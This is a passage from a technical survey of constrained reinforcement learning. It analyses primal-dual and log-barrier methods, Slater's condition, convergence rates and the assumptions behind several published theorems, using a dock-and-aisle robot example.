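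Their theorems also require the regularised cost to stay between 0 and 1 and the regulariser to have a bounded slope. A true barrier meets neither requirement because it tends to infinity at the boundary. A barrier capped at a finite height meets both, but a large enough gain in reward can outweigh it. A strictly convex regulariser also tends to make the optimal policy random, in which case the tabular theorem again does not apply.

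The data-collection part of the second algorithm seems easier to transfer, since it requires neither a deterministic nor an optimal policy. If some policy reaches every state, a constrained learner that explored in the same way would too, though not necessarily safely. Li and Lan see an advantage in their learner no longer repeating risky actions once it has identified them as poor, and deliberate exploration loses that advantage.

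In the earlier variant of the robot example, with a constraint reward of 0.05 in the dock, the robot may spend at most 4.8 per cent of its discounted time in the aisle. A policy that leaves the dock with probability 0.0056 at each step and then stays out meets this limit exactly. With $\varepsilon_\pi=0.05$, the version of this policy that collects the data leaves the dock with probability 0.03 and spends 18 per cent of its discounted time in the aisle.

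## Primal-dual methods and Slater's condition

In the constrained robot problem, adding half of the constraint value to the reward value made a failed inequality hold. The weight of 1/2 is a Lagrange multiplier. The right multiplier isn't known in advance, so primal-dual methods learn it together with the policy. They raise the multiplier while the current policy violates the constraint, lower it while the policy satisfies the constraint with slack, and improve the policy on the weighted sum of the two values.

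### The Lagrangian method

With one constraint, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_0(\pi)+\lambda V_1(\pi),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

For a fixed $\lambda\ge 0$, maximising $V_0+\lambda V_1$ is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with one-step reward $r_0+\lambda r_1$. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value that any policy reaches in this problem. It is never below the constrained optimum $V_0^*$, because the optimal safe policy has $V_1\ge 0$. Since the CMDP is a linear program in the visitation distribution, some multiplier $\lambda^*$ gives $D(\lambda^*)=V_0^*$. This multiplier is the rate at which the best reward value falls as the constraint tightens. For the robot it is 1/2, so requiring $V_1\ge 1$ instead of $V_1\ge 0$ lowers the best reward value by 0.5, from 5 to 4.5.

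The simplest algorithm maximises $L$ completely, replaces $\lambda$ by $\lambda-\eta V_1(\pi)$ (or by zero if that is negative), and repeats. If the robot spends a share $x$ of its time in the aisle, then $L=10\lambda+10(1-2\lambda)x$, so stay-out maximises $L$ when $\lambda<1/2$ and never leaving the dock maximises it when $\lambda>1/2$. If $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda$ starts at zero, seven rounds of stay-out raise $\lambda$ to 0.56. The algorithm then repeats a cycle of nine rounds, with stay-out in five and the robot in its dock in four. These are the nine policies from the first section, whose average is optimal even though no individual policy among them is.

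Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, analyse a gentler version called NPG-PD, which takes one policy step for each multiplier step:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\propto\pi_t(a|s)\exp\Big(\tfrac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}\big[A_0^t(s,a)+\lambda_tA_1^t(s,a)\big]\Big),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{[0,\Lambda]}\big(\lambda_t-\eta_2V_1(\pi_t)\big).$$

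Here $A_0^t$ and $A_1^t$ are the advantages for the reward and the constraint, and the projection moves any multiplier outside $[0,\Lambda]$ to the nearest end of the interval.

### How a safety margin bounds the multiplier

Suppose a policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies the constraint with margin $\xi$. Since $D(\lambda^*)$ is the maximum over all policies, it is at least what $\bar\pi$ scores:

$$V_0^*=D(\lambda^*)\ \ge\ V_0(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*V_1(\bar\pi)\ \ge\ V_0(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\xi.$$

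Rearranging gives

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V_0^*-V_0(\bar\pi)}{\xi}\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\xi},$$

because reward values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 0.5, the bound is $1/(0.1\times0.5)=20$.

The robot variant with a constraint reward of 0.05 in the dock has this margin. Its Lagrangian is $10x+\lambda(0.5-10.5x)$, so the true multiplier is $10/10.5\approx0.95$. The first inequality gives exactly this number, since $V_0^*\approx0.476$ and a robot that never leaves the dock gets zero reward. But that bound depends on $V_0^*$, which is unknown, so a user has to use the looser bound of 20.

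Given this bound, Ding and colleagues choose $\Lambda=2/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, which is 40 here, so that the projection interval contains the optimal multiplier with a margin. Without the projection, a proof would have to show or assume that the multipliers stay bounded during the run. Such an assumption would be algorithm-dependent, and it would matter a great deal because the analysis multiplies any error in the estimated constraint advantages by $\lambda_t$. With $\eta_2=1/\sqrt T$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the general bound on an unprojected multiplier is $10\sqrt T$, or 10,000 after a million updates. The projection caps the multiplier at 40 whatever happens during training.

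The user must still know a lower bound on the margin. If the cap is too low, the method fails. With a cap of 0.4, for instance, the original robot maximises at best $4+2x$, which favours stay-out, so the learner would move towards a policy with $V_1=-8$ and never correct it. Underestimating the margin is safe, but it widens the interval and makes the method less efficient.

### From the multiplier to a convergence rate

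The proof for NPG-PD uses the same divergence to $\pi^*$ as the mirror-descent arguments in the previous section, but it must account for unsafe policies that get higher reward than $\pi^*$.

1. The policy updates bound the average of $[V_0(\pi^*)-V_0(\pi_t)]+\lambda_t[V_1(\pi^*)-V_1(\pi_t)]$. Neither value needs to improve at every update, and in general neither does.
2. The multiplier starts at zero and its square cannot end below zero. Expanding the square over the updates shows that the constraint terms can hide only a small reward shortfall, which bounds the average shortfall itself.
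3. Comparing the learned multipliers with the fixed value $\Lambda$ bounds the average shortfall plus $\Lambda$ times the average violation. An unsafe policy can exceed $V_0^*$ by at most $\lambda^*$ per unit of violation. Since $\Lambda\ge2\lambda^*$, at least half of the penalty is left over, and this bounds the violation.

With exact gradients and one softmax parameter per state-action pair, the resulting bounds after $T$ updates are

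$$\text{average shortfall}\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},\qquad \text{average violation}\le\frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=0.5$, they are $700/\sqrt T$ and $600/\sqrt T$. Bringing both down to 0.1 takes 49 million updates. (The violation bound grows again for large margins, but a policy with margin 5 also has margin 0.7, so the user can insert the smaller number.)

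Neither bound contains the number of states or a mismatch ratio. When Ding and colleagues apply plain gradients directly to the action probabilities, they obtain a rate of only $T^{-1/4}$, and the bound contains the square of a mismatch ratio for the starting distribution. This bound also requires an initial policy that earns at least as much as the constrained optimum.

### Slater's condition does not provide exploration

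The natural gradient removes the mismatch ratio because multiplying by the inverse Fisher matrix cancels the visitation distribution. Every state then receives a full-sized update, even one the current policy never reaches. But this requires knowing the exact advantages in that state, which a learner has to estimate from data.

Slater's condition does not ensure exploration. The robot satisfies it with a margin of 10 by never leaving the dock, but that policy produces no data about the aisle. Similarly, suppose the corridor with 20 states and ten actions has a constraint that every policy satisfies by a wide margin. The optimal multiplier is then zero, but a learner that relies on uniformly random actions still needs about $10^{20}$ runs to reach the end.

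Ding and colleagues get exploration from the starting distribution. In the sampled version of NPG-PD, data collection begins at a state-action pair drawn from a distribution $\nu_0$ and stops after a random number of steps. The learner runs the policy from the final pair to estimate the action's value, then again from the same state to estimate the state's value. Ordinary resets aren't enough for this, because the robot has to return to the sampled state. A simulator can put it there, or a person can carry it back.

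For policies with general parameters, the error after $T$ updates with $K$ samples each is of order $1/\sqrt T+1/\sqrt K$, plus a term for the transfer error. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates with $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples each, or about $1/\varepsilon^4$ trajectories in total. An earlier version from 2020 needed $1/\varepsilon^6$, and its analysis held only if the value estimates stayed bounded. Changing the regression procedure removed that condition.

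The transfer error can easily dominate the result. The bound on the average reward shortfall contains

$$\frac{1+2/\xi}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}},$$

which is $5000\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=0.5$. To keep this term below 0.1, $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ has to be below $4\times10^{-10}$.

### Which conditions concern the iterates

The sampled theorem for general parameters mixes types of assumption. It assumes that the gradients of $\log\pi$ are bounded at the policies visited, which is an algorithm-dependent condition. The underlying convergence result also assumes bounds on the regression and transfer errors at those policies, and on a relative condition number that measures how well $\nu_0$ covers the directions that matter for the optimal policy.

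Fisher non-degeneracy, by contrast, is a condition on the whole policy class. As written, it must hold for every parameter vector and every distribution over state-action pairs. No policy class with two or more parameters can satisfy this, because a distribution concentrated on a single pair gives a Fisher matrix with at most one non-zero eigenvalue. The learner's regression uses only the visitation distributions it samples from, so the condition makes sense if restricted to those.

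For log-linear policies, whose parameters are weights on fixed features $\phi(s,a)$, Ding and colleagues make the corresponding assumption that all eigenvalues of $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ are at least some $\sigma_F>0$ under every sampling distribution in the run. This assumption is unnecessary if the smallest eigenvalue under the starting distribution $\nu_0$ is positive. Each sampling distribution is at least $(1-\gamma)\nu_0$, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least $1-\gamma$ times the one under $\nu_0$. If the robot has one feature per state-action pair and starts equally often from each of its four pairs, $\sigma_F=0.1\times0.25=0.025$ works for every policy.

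The user can compute this number before the run, and it does not depend on the learner's behaviour. The same step fails for neural networks because their gradient features change with the parameters, so a $\nu_0$ that covers the features at one policy may not cover them at the next.

### Zero violation on average

Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tighten the constraint in the natural-gradient method from $V_1\ge0$ to $V_1\ge\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a safety buffer. Their algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ trajectories, and its average violation is exactly zero.

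Their bound contains both the margin and the multiplier cap. After substituting one into the other, the number of trajectories for $m$ constraints is of order

$$\frac{m^4}{\xi^4(1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^4},$$

so halving the margin multiplies the cost by 16. The buffer also has to fit inside the Slater margin, which is a stricter limit than the $1/(1-\gamma)$ that Bai and colleagues mention. With one constraint, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=0.5$, two of the terms in their formula for $\kappa$ add up to $50/\sqrt T$. These terms alone exceed the margin until $T$ reaches 10,000 updates.

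The buffer reduces reward by at most $\kappa/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, apart from a term for the limits of the policy class. This bound is $20\kappa$ in this example, but the robot variant with the same margin loses only $0.95\kappa$, which is its true multiplier times the buffer.

All the exploration conditions here apply to the whole policy class. Full Fisher non-degeneracy, with constant $\mu_F$, must hold at every parameter vector, and the transfer error must stay below $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ for every parameter vector and multiplier. The class must also approximate every stationary policy with an error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{bias2}}$ in each action probability. Bai and colleagues suggest that both errors vanish for a sufficiently rich class, such as softmax, but softmax policies violate full Fisher non-degeneracy.

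The conflict is more general. Suppose there are finitely many actions, runs can start in any state, and $\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta\|$ never exceeds $M_g$. A class that approximates deterministic policies closely must contain policies with a nearly vanishing Fisher matrix. Working this out for $d$ parameters gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{bias2}}\ \ge\ \frac{d\,\mu_F}{M_g^2+d\,\mu_F}.$$

With $d=10$, $\mu_F=0.01$ and $M_g^2=2$, the right-hand side is about 0.048. At $\gamma=0.9$, the theorem multiplies this error by $1/(1-\gamma)^2=100$, giving 4.8 before constants, nearly half of the highest possible reward value. A larger $\mu_F$ makes the regression easier but requires the policy class to stay further from deterministic policies.

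The method's data requirements are also unclear. Bai and colleagues' comparison table lists it as working without a generative model, but their value-estimation routine takes access to one as an input. Like the sample-based NPG-PD, the routine runs the policy more than once from the same sampled state.

Their experiment compared a buffer of 0.5 with no buffer over 7,000 updates on one random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. The reward curves were similar, but the violation disappeared only with the buffer. This confirms that the buffer works as intended, but one problem with a hand-picked buffer provides little evidence about the buffer size that the theorem prescribes.

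### Two alternating policies

The error cancellation described in the first section also determines the learner's final policy. Suppose the learner alternates between two policies, under which the robot spends 45 and 55 per cent of its time in the aisle. Their constraint values, $+1$ and $-1$, average to zero, and their reward values average to the optimal 5. Yet half of the iterates are unsafe, and a learner that stops after an even number of updates ends on the unsafe policy.

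Even with a buffer of $\kappa=0.5$, half of the iterates could be unsafe, because the constraint values could alternate between $+1.5$ and $-0.5$ and still average the required 0.5.

The averaged guarantee applies to the mixture policy and to the single policy with the same visitation distribution, which the NPG-PD proof uses. But computing that single policy from the iterates requires the transition probabilities, and the guarantee does not extend to the final policy if someone deploys that instead.

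Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, consider averaged guarantees unsuitable for safety-critical applications for this reason. Their earlier primal-dual method achieved an averaged guarantee for general parameterized policies with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which matches the known lower bound in its dependence on $\varepsilon$. It did not guarantee that the iterates themselves converge.

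### Regularised and optimistic updates

Finding the right multiplier does not by itself stop the oscillation, because at $\lambda=1/2$ the robot's Lagrangian is the same for every policy. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues use the term "scalarisation fallacy" for the belief that a fixed multiplier turns a CMDP into an ordinary problem.

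Their first method, RPG-PD, changes the Lagrangian to

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=V_0(\pi)+\lambda V_1(\pi)+\tau\big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\big),$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the policy's discounted entropy and $\tau$ is small. The policy maximises this function and the multiplier minimises it. The entropy term breaks ties between policies, while the quadratic term pulls the multiplier towards zero at every step. Together they act like friction on the oscillation, and they leave exactly one solution, slightly displaced from the original one.

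RPG-PD also keeps every action probability above $\varepsilon_0/|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, because the entropy term would otherwise produce unbounded gradients. The algorithm enforces this lower bound on its iterates, so it does not have to be assumed.

With step size $\eta$, the squared distance to the displaced solution shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-\eta\tau}$ per update until it reaches a level of order $\eta/\tau$. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the original optimum, the proof takes $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon^2$ and $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon^4$. This takes about $1/(\eta\tau)$ updates, or $1/\varepsilon^6$ up to logarithmic factors. Every policy from that point on has a shortfall and a violation of at most $\varepsilon$.

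These updates use exact gradients. With features and estimated gradients, the theorem also requires regression and transfer errors of order $\varepsilon^8$ at the policies visited, which is again a condition on the iterates. Even if the regression error falls as fast as $1/K$ in the number of samples $K$, each update takes about $1/\varepsilon^8$ samples, for a total of order $1/\varepsilon^{14}$. Mondal and Aggarwal's comparison table lists the sample complexity of RPG-PD as $1/\varepsilon^6$, but that is the number of updates.

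The second method, OPG-PD, takes a trial step, evaluates the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original point. This damps the oscillation without changing the problem, and the distance to the set of optimal solutions shrinks geometrically. The theorem assumes that all optimal policies have the same state visitation distribution and that a run can start in any state. The robot example meets the first condition, since every optimal policy spends half its time in the aisle, but fails the second because the robot always starts in the dock.

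If half of its runs started in the aisle, the theorem would apply, but the geometric convergence it guarantees could be too slow to be useful. The step size could not exceed $1.25\times10^{-4}$, and the guaranteed time to halve the squared distance would be at least $4.7\times10^{15}/c^2$ updates, where $c$ is an unspecified constant of the problem.

The method did much better in a small experiment. With the same step size for all methods, NPG-PD oscillated and its final policy violated the constraint, while RPG-PD and OPG-PD both ended up satisfying it. OPG-PD converged fastest with a step size of 0.2, which exceeds the theorem's limit for any problem with at least two actions. The experiment therefore shows the idea works in one case but doesn't test the guarantee.

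Both theorems that assume exact gradients leave out exploration. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their setting "circumvents the exploration difficulty" and leave learning from online exploration as an open problem.

### Last-iterate guarantees for general parameters

C-PG, a primal-dual method that Montenegro and colleagues published in 2024, extended last-iterate guarantees to general policy parameters. Mondal and Aggarwal give its sample complexity as $1/\varepsilon^7$. Montenegro and colleagues call the method exploration-agnostic because it covers both learners that randomise their actions and learners that randomise their policy parameters. Its guarantee still relies on gradient domination, which requires every policy in the class with a small gradient to be nearly optimal, up to a fixed error. Gradient domination holds, for example, under Fisher non-degeneracy with a small transfer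 error.

Mondal and Aggarwal reduce the sample complexity to $1/\varepsilon^4$ for a policy class with no transfer error. Their method, PDR-ANPG, uses the same two regularisers as RPG-PD but estimates the natural gradient with accelerated stochastic gradient descent.

| Method | Cost for accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Data access | Guarantee | Main exploration-related conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
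| NPG-PD, exact | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates | Exact values in all states | Average | None beyond exact values |
| NPG-PD, sampled | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories | Chosen starting pairs, repeated runs from sampled states | Average | Class-wide (Fisher) and on the iterates |
| Bai and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories | Repeated runs from sampled states | Average, zero violation | Class-wide |
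| RPG-PD, exact | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ updates | Exact values in all states | Last iterate | None beyond exact values |
| OPG-PD | $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ updates | Exact values in all states | Last iterate | On the problem |
| PDR-ANPG | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples | Repeated runs from sampled states | Last iterate | Class-wide (transfer error) |

PDR-ANPG does not use RPG-PD's floor on action probabilities. The entropy term effectively adds a bonus of $-\log\pi(a|s)$ for each action, which grows without limit as the action becomes rare. Mondal and Aggarwal prove that the resulting advantages are still bounded on average over the policy's own actions. This is because the average weights a rare action's large bonus by the action's small probability, and $p(\ln p)^2$ never exceeds 0.55 for any probability $p$.

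To use this, the learner has to compute the average over actions instead of sampling one action. In each sampled state, it runs the policy once for every available action, in addition to the runs that find the state and estimate its value. With 30 actions, one gradient sample takes 32 trajectories, 30 of which begin by returning to the same state. The proof no longer requires a bound on the iterates' action probabilities, but the environment must be able to restore a given state repeatedly, and the learner has to try every action there, including dangerous ones.

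For a class with a positive transfer error, the sample complexity is

$$\tilde O\big(\varepsilon^{-2}\min\{\varepsilon^{-2},\,\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}^{-1/3}\}\big),$$

and both the final shortfall and the final violation are of order $\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}^{1/6}$. Mondal and Aggarwal point out that the rate improves to $1/\varepsilon^2$ once $\varepsilon$ is below $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}^{1/6}$. But that is where the fixed error takes over. With $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}=10^{-6}$, the fixed error is of order 0.1, and the cost of bringing $\varepsilon$ down to 0.1 still grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$. Below 0.1 each further halving of $\varepsilon$ costs only four times as much data, but the guarantee stays at about 0.1.

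## Staying feasible throughout training

A last-iterate guarantee covers only the final policy. A primal-dual learner that starts its multiplier at zero must violate a binding constraint during training, because the multiplier rises only while the current policy is unsafe. The log-barrier method keeps every policy iterate safe by starting from a safe policy and never reaching the constraint boundary.

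### The log barrier

Ni and Kamgarpour replace the constrained problem with the maximisation of

$$B_\eta(\theta)=V_0(\theta)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^m\log V_i(\theta),$$

where $\eta>0$ is the barrier weight. As a constraint value $V_i$ approaches zero from above, its logarithm tends to minus infinity, so a learner that keeps increasing $B_\eta$ cannot approach the boundary too closely.

For the robot that always starts in the dock, the best policies satisfy $V_0=5-\tfrac12V_1$. Maximising $5-\tfrac12V_1+\eta\log V_1$ gives $V_1=2\eta$ and $V_0=5-\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, the resulting policy has a constraint value of 0.2 and loses 0.1 of reward. With $m$ constraints and a complete policy class, the loss in reward is at most $m\eta$.

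The gradient of the barrier objective is

$$\nabla B_\eta=\nabla V_0+\sum_i\frac{\eta}{V_i}\nabla V_i,$$

so $\eta/V_i$ plays the role of the Lagrange multiplier. At the robot's solution it equals 1/2, the multiplier from the previous section. A primal-dual method learns this number from past violations, whereas here it depends only on how close the current policy is to the boundary.

The algorithm, LB-SGD, comes from a 2024 paper by Usmanova and colleagues on general non-convex problems. Applying their analysis directly would guarantee only an approximately stationary point, after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^7$ samples. Ni and Kamgarpour use the structure of a CMDP to prove near-optimality.

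### Estimating the gradient and limiting the step

The learner estimates the values by averaging over $n$ runs of $H$ steps. To estimate a gradient from the same runs, it multiplies each discounted reward by the sum of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the actions taken up to that step, adds the products within each run, and averages the totals over the $n$ runs.

The difficult term is $1/V_i$. An error of $e$ in the estimate of $V_i$ changes $1/V_i$ by about $e/V_i^2$, so the permitted error shrinks with the square of the constraint value. Reducing the error to $e$ by averaging takes about $1/e^2$ runs, which gives the batch size its inverse fourth power.

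A correct gradient does not make the update safe, because a long step can still cross the boundary. Let $\underline V_i$ be a lower confidence bound on $V_i$ and $\overline\beta_i$ an upper confidence bound on how fast $V_i$ changes in the direction of the step. The learner uses the step size

$$h_t=\min\left\{\frac{1}{\hat M_t},\ \min_i\frac{\underline V_i}{\sqrt{M\underline V_i}+2\overline\beta_i}\cdot\frac{1}{\|\hat\nabla B_\eta\|}\right\},$$

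where $M$ bounds the curvature of the value functions. The second limit ensures that no constraint value falls by more than half in one update. The first prevents the learner from overshooting on the barrier itself, whose curvature near the policy is at most

$$\hat M_t=M+\sum_i\frac{10M\eta}{\underline V_i}+8\eta\sum_i\frac{\overline\beta_i^{\,2}}{\underline V_i^{\,2}}.$$

Both limits tighten near the boundary, so steps there are short as well as expensive.

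A single step can at most halve a constraint value, but twenty halvings in a row would reduce it by a factor of about a million. The proof must therefore also show why the values stop falling.

### The extended Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition

That reason is a constraint qualification. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that there are constants $0<\nu\le\nu_s$ and $\ell>0$, where $\nu_s$ is the margin of the starting policy, such that every feasible parameter $\theta$ has a direction $s_\theta$ of length 1 with

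$$\langle s_\theta,\nabla V_i(\theta)\rangle>\ell\quad\text{for every } i \text{ with } 0<V_i(\theta)\le\nu.$$

In words, wherever some constraints are nearly violated, a single direction improves all of them at a rate above $\ell$. The ordinary Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification (MFCQ) requires such a direction only at points exactly on the boundary, where the rate must be positive but needs no common lower bound.

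The extended condition is class-wide. It covers every feasible parameter, including those that no run visits, and the proof uses it to control the iterates:

1. Take the constraints with $V_i\le\eta$ and multiply their values together. The user sets $\eta\le\nu$, so the condition applies to all of them.
2. Each of these constraints pulls the barrier gradient inward with strength at least $\eta\ell/V_i$ along $s_\theta$. Once the smallest value falls below a certain multiple of $\eta$, this pull outweighs everything else in the gradient, including the estimation error.
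3. From then on an update cannot reduce the product. One value may still fall, but only if another rises.
4. Since no value can more than halve in one step, the product cannot jump far below the level at which step 3 takes effect.

If $m$ values have a product of at least $(\kappa\eta)^m$ and none exceeds $\eta$, the smallest is at least $\kappa^m\eta$. This is roughly why the guaranteed floor contains a power of $m$. With probability at least $1-mT\delta$, every iterate satisfies $V_i\ge c\eta$, where

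$$c=\left(\frac{\ell(1-\gamma)^2}{4M_g(1+\tfrac{4m}{3})}\right)^m$$

and $M_g$ bounds the length of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$.

### The theorem and its constants

The full theorem also assumes bounds on the first and second derivatives of $\log\pi_\theta$, relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy with constant $\mu_F$, and a transfer error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$. These must hold for all feasible parameters, and the known safe start concerns one fixed policy, so none of the assumptions is specifically about the policies visited in training.

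With high probability, all iterates are then feasible and the returned policy has a shortfall of order

$$\varepsilon\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_F}+\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{\ell^m(1-\gamma)^{2m+1}},$$

after a number of samples of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu_F\,\varepsilon^{6}\,\ell^{6m}\,(1-\gamma)^{10+12m}},$$

up to logarithms. The learner sets $\eta$ proportional to $\varepsilon$. Each batch then takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ trajectories, because the iterates may come within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, and convergence takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates. The factor $\ell^{-6m}$ splits in the same way, with $\ell^{-4m}$ from the batches and $\ell^{-2m}$ from the updates.

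For $\ell=0.1$ and two constraints, $\ell^{-6m}=10^{12}$. For $\gamma=0.9$ the discount factor contributes another $10^{34}$, while $\varepsilon^{-6}$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is only a million. A third constraint with the same $\ell$ would multiply the bound by $10^{18}$. (A slope of 0.1 is shallow on this scale. With $M_g=\sqrt2$, as for softmax, value gradients can be as long as 141, and at $\ell=10$ the factor for two constraints would be $10^{-12}$. The theorem does not tell the user which slope to expect.)

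The transfer error suffers too. In the same example its multiplier is $10^7$, so keeping that term below 0.1 requires $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}<10^{-16}$, even before constants.

Ni and Kamgarpour's rate is $1/\varepsilon^6$, whereas Bai and colleagues need $1/\varepsilon^4$ for zero violation on average. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the extra $1/\varepsilon^2$ to safe exploration, which is too strong a conclusion because both rates are upper bounds for particular algorithms. They also leave open whether the extra factor comes from the algorithm and its analysis or from the safety requirement.

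The experiment used a gridworld with softmax policies, which violate the Fisher condition when they are nearly deterministic. Two competing methods, a log barrier with a fixed step size and RPG-PD, also kept every policy safe once their step sizes were tuned by hand. LB-SGD needed no such tuning and found the optimal policy with fewer samples than RPG-PD. The results support the adaptive step size but do not test the exponent.

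### What happens without the condition

Safe exploration survives without the constraint qualification. Ni and Kamgarpour show in an appendix that a known safe start and smooth policies are enough, if the batches are large. With accurate gradients the barrier objective does not fall from one update to the next. The reward value can gain at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the logarithms can lose at most $1/(\eta(1-\gamma))$ in total, and every iterate satisfies

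$$V_i(\theta_t)\ \ge\ \nu_s^m(1-\gamma)^{m-1}\exp\Big(\frac{-1}{\eta(1-\gamma)}\Big).$$

If we leave out the discount factor, as their discussion does, the floor is of order $\exp(-1/\eta)$ instead of $\eta$. At $\eta=0.1$, that means $\exp(-10)\approx0.000045$ instead of 0.1, so the boundary is about 2,200 times closer. The batch size grows with the inverse fourth power of the distance, so each update needs about $2.4\times10^{13}$ times as many trajectories.

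For $\gamma=0.9$, the exponential is $\exp(-100)$, about $4\times10^{-44}$. Under the condition, with two constraints, $\ell=0.1$ and $M_g=\sqrt2$, the guaranteed floor is about $2\times10^{-10}$, which is much larger but still far below 0.1.

So safety is possible without the condition, but the condition makes it easier to achieve. Dropping the condition also weakens the optimality guarantee, because the transfer-error term grows by a factor of order $\exp(1/\eta)$.

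The exponential is a worst-case bound, and the example that accompanies it shows something milder. It asks for the largest value of $-y$ subject to

$$y^{2k+1}+x\ge0,\qquad y^{2k+1}-2x\ge0,$$

with $k$ a positive integer. The solution is $(0,0)$, where the constraint gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(-2,0)$. They point in opposite directions, so any small move that improves one constraint at a positive rate worsens the other, and MFCQ fails. The barrier's maximum lies at $y=(4k+2)\eta$, and the constraint values there are of order $\eta^{2k+1}$. For $k=1$ and $\eta=0.001$, the smaller one is $1.6\times10^{-7}$. Ascent on the barrier leads the iterates to this point.

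Since $k$ can be any positive integer, no fixed power of $\eta$ bounds the distance for all problems of this kind. The dependence on $\eta$ is worse than proportional but not exponential, despite the claim in the main text that the example illustrates $\exp(-1/\eta)$. The example is also a two-variable optimisation problem, not a CMDP.

### When Slater's condition is enough

Unlike the example, a CMDP has constraints that are linear in the visitation distribution. Suppose that the policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies every constraint with margin $\xi$, and let $\bar d$ be its visitation distribution. From the current distribution $d$, move a share $\alpha$ of the way towards $\bar d$. By linearity,

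$$V_i\big((1-\alpha)d+\alpha\bar d\big)=V_i(d)+\alpha\big[V_i(\bar d)-V_i(d)\big],$$

so each constraint value rises at the rate $V_i(\bar d)-V_i(d)\ge\xi-V_i(d)$. This is at least the margin minus the distance to the boundary. For all constraints with $V_i(d)\le\xi/2$ the rate is at least $\xi/2$, and the same direction serves all of them. In this space, Slater's condition therefore implies the extended condition. The distance between two visitation distributions is at most $\sqrt2$, so any $\ell$ below $\xi/(2\sqrt2)$ will do.

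In the robot variant with a margin of 0.5, a policy with a constraint value of 0.1 improves at a rate of 0.4 as it moves towards staying in the dock.

The same linearity rules out the behaviour in the example. If the policy class contains every policy, the barrier's maximum over visitation distributions satisfies

$$V_i\ \ge\ \frac{\eta\,\xi}{m\eta+1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

This holds because moving from the maximum towards $\bar d$ cannot increase $B_\eta$. For the original robot with $\eta=0.1$, the bound is 0.099 and the true value is 0.2. Slater's condition alone thus keeps the learner's target at a distance proportional to $\eta$, but it does not constrain the iterates on the way there, which move through parameter space.

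To carry the argument over to parameters, the learner needs a change of parameters that produces the desired change in $d$. If the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, that change is

$$\frac{\bar d(s)}{d(s)}\,\big(\bar\pi(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\big)$$

in each state $s$. The mismatch ratio has returned, this time between the strictly safe policy and the current one. If the current policy rarely visits a state in which the safe policy spends much of its time, its action probabilities there have to change a lot to have any effect. The slope per unit of change is then small.

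When every state has a starting probability of at least $\rho_{\min}>0$, the length of this change is at most $\sqrt2/((1-\gamma)\rho_{\min})$. Slater's condition then implies the extended condition for any

$$\ell<\frac{\xi(1-\gamma)\rho_{\min}}{2\sqrt2}.$$

If half of the robot's runs start in the aisle, its margin is 9 and the right-hand side is about 0.16. Coverage by the starting distribution is sufficient but not necessary. A robot that always starts in the dock spends about half its time in each state when it is near the boundary, so its mismatch ratio is only about 2.

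The derivation can break down after a different parameterisation, and one constraint is enough to show it. Suppose the robot always leaves the dock and returns from the aisle with probability $8/9+\theta^3$, where $\theta$ runs from 0 to about 0.48. At $\theta=0$ the constraint value is zero, and at the upper end the policy is the shuttle, with a value of 0.53. Slater's condition holds, but the slope in $\theta$ vanishes at the boundary, so no positive $\ell$ works. In visitation space the way back is as steep as before. (The remark by Ni and Kamgarpour that a CMDP with a single constraint satisfies their condition trivially is therefore wrong without further assumptions on the parameterisation.)

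Softmax policies have a similar problem. Their parameters have to change by the amount above divided by $\pi(a|s)$, so the required change grows without bound as an action becomes rare. If every action probability is at least 0.05, the bound on the slope for the robot with mixed starts falls from 0.16 to 0.008, and $\ell^{-6}$ rises from about 62,000 to about 4 trillion.

In a small or restricted policy class, there may be no parameter change that moves the visitation distribution towards $\bar d$. Improving one constraint may then require worsening another, even though the class contains a strictly safe policy.

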